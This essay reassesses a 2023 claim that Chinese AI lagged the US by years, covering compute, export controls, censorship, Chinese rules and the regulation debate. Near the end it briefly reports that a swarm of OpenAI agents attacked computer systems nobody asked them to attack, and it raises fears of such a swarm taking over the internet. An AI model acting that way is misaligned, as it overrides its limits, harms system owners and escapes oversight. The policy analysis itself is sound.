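Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

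Chinese chipmakers can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

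The essay's point about dependence on Nvidia also held up for some time. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, only two models developed exclusively in China had been trained on Chinese chips by 2025. Weak software is one reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs.

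China has much less computing power, but US export controls did not cause all of the difference. Chinese companies also have less money to spend, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without the controls. Epoch estimates that the six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Smuggling also makes the effect of the export controls harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI compute in the country. The controls were therefore much weaker in practice than as written, and Chinese progress under them shows little about what strict enforcement would have done. Renting chips abroad complicates the assessment too, because a chip in a Malaysian data centre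 does not count as Chinese even when a Chinese company is using it.

Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was Beijing's own choice. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have nearly as much computing power as the chips smuggled into China, by Epoch's median estimate. Letting them in would have added roughly 30% to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Beijing held them back to reduce its dependence on American technology, Reuters reported, although Chinese companies needed more computing power.

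The controls very likely slowed Chinese developers; DeepSeek's founder and researchers both described chips or compute as a limit. The size of the effect is unknown, because there is no comparable country to show how these developers would have done with free access to chips. The essay was right that chips were a constraint, but the constraint did not keep Chinese models years behind.

### Censorship and usefulness

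Xiao and her co-authors predicted that Chinese developers would have to trade usefulness for political control. That trade-off has turned out to be narrow, because a model can refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and still be very good at maths and programming.

Chinese models are censored. In January 2025 Promptfoo, an American company that makes tools for testing AI models, tested R1 with 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China, and R1 refused about 85% of them. The developer Leonard Lin had found refusals in Qwen2 the year before. Lin could remove most of them by editing the model, but many of the answers that replaced them followed the Chinese government's line.

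Slanted answers are harder to notice than refusals. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested.

Censorship seems to do little harm to performance on other subjects. Perplexity reported that its uncensored version of R1 did about as well as the original on maths and reasoning tests. This is only a partial check, because Perplexity retrained a finished model, which might have turned out differently if it had been built without censorship from the start.

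In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found a possible case of censorship damaging work that has nothing to do with politics. R1 normally wrote code with security flaws 19% of the time, but 27% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, which may have been R1's political training.

Foreign companies have adopted Chinese models despite their censorship. Airbnb uses them for customer service and Cursor for programming tools, where subjects like Tibet rarely come up, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it. Censorship is a more serious problem for newspapers and schools, and for people in China who have to use the official apps.

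### The rules after April 2023

Xiao and her co-authors judged China's rules for generative AI by a draft that the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had published in April 2023. The final rules came out on 13 July, six weeks after the essay, and were noticeably softer.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Developers must take effective steps to make it more so |
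| Output | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Developers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining | Developers must correct the problem and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Politics | Output must reflect "core socialist values" | The requirement remains |

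The changes to the first two rows matter most. No developer could guarantee that trillions of words were true, or that a chatbot would never make a mistake, so the draft would have put every company in breach. Under the final rules a company could comply by making a reasonable effort. The exemption also let laboratories build and test models without first seeking approval.

Approval for public use was slow at first. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, more than five months after presenting it. The process then sped up, and by the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services, 238 of them that year. The rules may well have delayed Chinese companies by some months in 2023, but they did not stop a large market from forming.

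A technical standard from February 2024 even limits how cautious a model can be. It requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a developer who blocked every question about Chinese history or politics would fail.

In January 2025, Schneider described the approval process as entirely about content moderation, with test questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Xi Jinping. He pointed out that a model could pass and still be able to help someone turn off a city's electricity.

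## What the authors and critics said later, and whether the case for regulation survives

Helen Toner has given up the essay's estimate of the lag but stands by its argument about regulation. She discussed both in an interview recorded in September 2025 and released in November by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast often covers AI risk. When the host, Rob Wiblin, reminded her of the figure of two to three years, she called it "clearly not right anymore" and put the lag at six to 12 months.

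The shortest gap Toner had seen was about three months, between o1 and R1, which surprised her. But she cited Brundage's view that o1 would be the easiest reasoning model to reproduce, and she knew of no Chinese model as good as o3, which OpenAI had previewed nine months earlier. Her range is consistent with Epoch AI's measurements from the time.

Toner also said the old estimate came from "some Chinese investors and folks over there", whereas the essay attributed it to Chinese AI researchers. The authors may have spoken to both. But investors are further from the technical work, so her account makes the estimate look a little weaker than it did in the essay.

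### Critics of the essay and of the wider belief

Toner recalled that after R1 appeared, some people, whom she didn't name, pointed back to the essay, called its estimate a joke and said there was no gap. They were right about the estimate but, as she said, they overstated their case, because American models were still ahead.

Other critics had broader targets. In March 2025, City Journal's *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race* described "years behind" as the recent conventional wisdom and reported that most experts now put the gap at six to nine months at most. The AI critic Gary Marcus went further in *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?*, writing that three Chinese papers had "annihilated any pretence that the US was decisively ahead". In *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, Davis attacked the circle around CSET, where Toner worked, but for its support of chip export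 controls.

The most direct demand for an admission of error came from a post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* lists failed predictions by prominent members of that community and others, but does not mention the essay. One is AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy's remark that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". Leahy replied that he had been describing the situation two years earlier, when only American companies were driving the race. Another commenter defended the old predictions, saying that China still lacked computing power and was following, as everyone had expected.

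A more sympathetic reader agreed that people had been wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter. But the reader called the author's other conclusion, that slowing down in the West was pointless because China wouldn't do the same, "still your own theory". Similarly, even if the essay's estimate of China's lag was wrong, that doesn't settle what the United States should do.

### Xiao on the economics of Chinese AI

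Xiao does not appear to have published a reassessment of the essay, and Toner's new estimate is not evidence of what Xiao thinks. Xiao's later comments on Chinese AI are about business. In early 2026 she told the journalist John Liu that so many Chinese companies give their models away because "there's no other choice", as Chinese consumers and businesses do not pay for software.

Liu reports in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* that Xiao also said Chinese AI companies were rushing to list on the stock market because they were burning through cash. She added that the domestic market is smaller than the American one and often requires heavy customisation, which makes it harder to earn a profit. Her remarks add a shortage of money to the constraints the essay emphasised, but in them she does not discuss the length of the lag.

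Some Chinese developers were more pessimistic than the headlines at the time. Justin Lin, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company a less than 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had joined Tencent, said China could catch up with Western advances very quickly but had not yet shown it could create new paradigms. Xiao and her co-authors had made a similar point when they compared China to a cyclist in the leaders' slipstream.

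### Ding and the diffusion of AI

Ding's case depends much less on the lag. In September 2023 he gave written testimony to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, titled *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (Ding, 2023). He distinguished innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce new breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through the economy, and argued that China was much weaker at diffusion.

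To compare the two, Ding sorted indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries. Research spending by a country's top three companies, for instance, counted towards innovation, and links between businesses and universities counted towards diffusion. The table shows each country's average world rank, where a lower number is better.

| Country | Innovation capacity | Diffusion capacity |
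|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

Ding also found that 159 American universities employed someone who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. In 2018, American companies had adopted cloud computing at more than twice the rate of Chinese companies. He quoted the essay's line that China trailed by "years, not months" and told the senators that claims about regulation letting China race ahead "do not hold water".

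If Ding is right about diffusion, that conclusion can hold even when the lag is short. A Chinese company might match an American model within six months, while Chinese factories and offices take many years to make good use of it.

But Ding's figures mostly cover older technologies, and nearly all of them predate ChatGPT. China is also working on this weakness. According to Transformer, China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI across industries. Ding limited his argument mainly to economic growth and accepted that breakthroughs might matter more for military power.

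That limit became important in May 2026, when Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*. In one scenario the United States has a commanding lead. In the other, China is nearly level with it and authoritarian governments come to dominate AI. The company argued that a government could deploy a new military capability "in weeks, not years", and wanted stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

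Ding replied in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He wrote that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through weapons. He also described an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the AI. Ding expected a whole economy or military to take far longer to adapt.

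One of Ding's readers objected that he did not take seriously the possibility of massive AI improvement within a short time, apart from one sentence on AI that improves itself. The criticism is fair, because the history of electricity is good evidence about technologies that people have to install and learn to use, but weaker evidence about software that can do some of that work itself. Cyberattacks may need very little diffusion, because a small team with a capable model can carry one out. Ding's argument is stronger for economic competition, where millions of businesses have to change how they work.

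### The argument from competition with China

The argument that the essay attacked has four premises:

1. Regulation would slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers would carry on at their own pace.
3. The delay would cost the United States its lead.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the regulation prevents.

Most estimates for 2026 put China two to eight months behind the United States in AI, which weakens the argument that America can regulate without losing its lead. That argument would have been strong if China were years behind, because almost any law that Congress was likely to pass would have slowed American developers by less than that.

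Opponents of regulation noticed the change. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 on the same day that Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. R1 did show that the competition was close, but it is poor evidence that the order had held anyone back, since OpenAI released o1 and previewed o3 while the order was in force.

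Proposals by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revived the dispute in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposed a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but called for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government might be able to block training or releases.

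Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He had already told the companies in September that they were free to slow down on their own. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he wanted AI companies to be disciplined through product liability and opposed a system of government approval. He told CBS News that concern about AI was "becoming a panic". None of these objections depends on China, so a longer American lead would not answer them.

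Trump's position does depend on China. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind, Reuters reported. A law that delayed American developers by a few weeks would meet that condition. But later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, although OpenAI's leaders also said that developers should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems.

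An opponent of Amodei's plan can make a serious case. A wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the American lead by the shortest estimates, and at least a quarter as long by the longest. The waits would add up over successive models, officials might take longer than the law intended, and Chinese companies would not have to wait. If a small lead in AI can bring a large military advantage, a few months is a lot to give up for checks that might find nothing.

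### How much regulation would slow developers

The size of the delay depends on the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. This is a rough guess by a supporter of such rules. If American progress slowed by 2% and nothing else changed, developers would lose about a week a year, and a seven-month lead would last nearly 30 years.

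China's experience also suggests that regulation need not cripple AI development, since Chinese developers narrowed the gap even though their chatbots needed approval. But the burden of checking for political content is a poor guide to the burden of checking whether a model is dangerous.

Amodei's waiting period would burden a company more than an audit would, but less than its length suggests, because the company could still sell the new model and continue its research with older ones. Chinese progress might also slow, as the essay predicted, but American lawmakers should not rely on that untested forecast.

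The essay's proposal to give legal force to existing federal principles was much milder than Amodei's and required no wait between models. A lead of months is enough for such rules, unless officials apply them very badly.

### Whether losing a few months would matter

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner questioned the word "race" because a race is won by whoever crosses the finish line first. She was willing to say that the United States was competing with China, but thought it far from clear that AI had a finish line. If the technology keeps improving and spreads gradually through many uses, being slightly ahead at one moment makes little difference to the outcome.

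Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likewise argues that competitors can and will reproduce advanced AI, and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Four years is much longer than any recent estimate of the lead in AI. But building a bomb required scarce materials and large factories, while a rival can copy a stolen model in full.

Toner thought American companies were not on track to stop the Chinese government from stealing their best models. Theft would make finishing training first less valuable, which would weaken the case for taking risks to do so. She did not consider this decisive, because a country also needs chips to run a stolen model widely and to develop a better one.

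In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better frontier model would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. Anthropic answers that some capabilities take effect almost at once, which is probably true of hacking. A few months' warning could let American companies fix weaknesses before a hostile government had a model able to find them.

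But this is an argument for keeping a lead, and regulation is only one of the things that affect that lead. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that closing the loopholes in the chip controls could create a lead of "years, not months". Amodei wants both strict chip controls and domestic regulation. So someone can take the Chinese threat very seriously without accepting that it rules out regulation.

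### If AI speeds up its own development

A short delay is most worrying if AI can greatly accelerate AI research. If the pace of progress doubles, a six-month lead represents as much progress as a 12-month lead did before, and a 90-day wait loses as much progress as a 180-day wait did. The leader's advantage could also keep growing if it gets the acceleration first.

In 2025, Toner treated a decisive race to self-improving AI as possible but unproven. A year later, in September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. This weakens Toner's distinction between a race and ongoing competition. But the acceleration has not yet given American companies a long public lead, as Kimi K3.1 Pro came within about two months of the frontier that autumn.

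Faster progress also makes regulation more urgent. Amodei described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet. Such an accident could harm the United States whether or not it was ahead of China. Developers also have less time to find such faults when each model helps to build the next.

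So self-improvement makes both waiting and not waiting riskier. Which risk grows more depends on how likely developers are to lose control of their systems, and how much they could learn from a delay. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. That is longer than the American lead, so such a delay would probably require China to slow down too, or much tighter chip controls to hold it back.

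Amodei proposed to pursue both, which may be difficult. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry had reacted with hostility to Amodei's essay, in which he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. Toner had little confidence in earlier talks. She told 80,000 Hours that when the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent AI policy experts and the Chinese sent specialists in dealing with America. By November 2026 the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but the two countries had not agreed to limit the pace of development.
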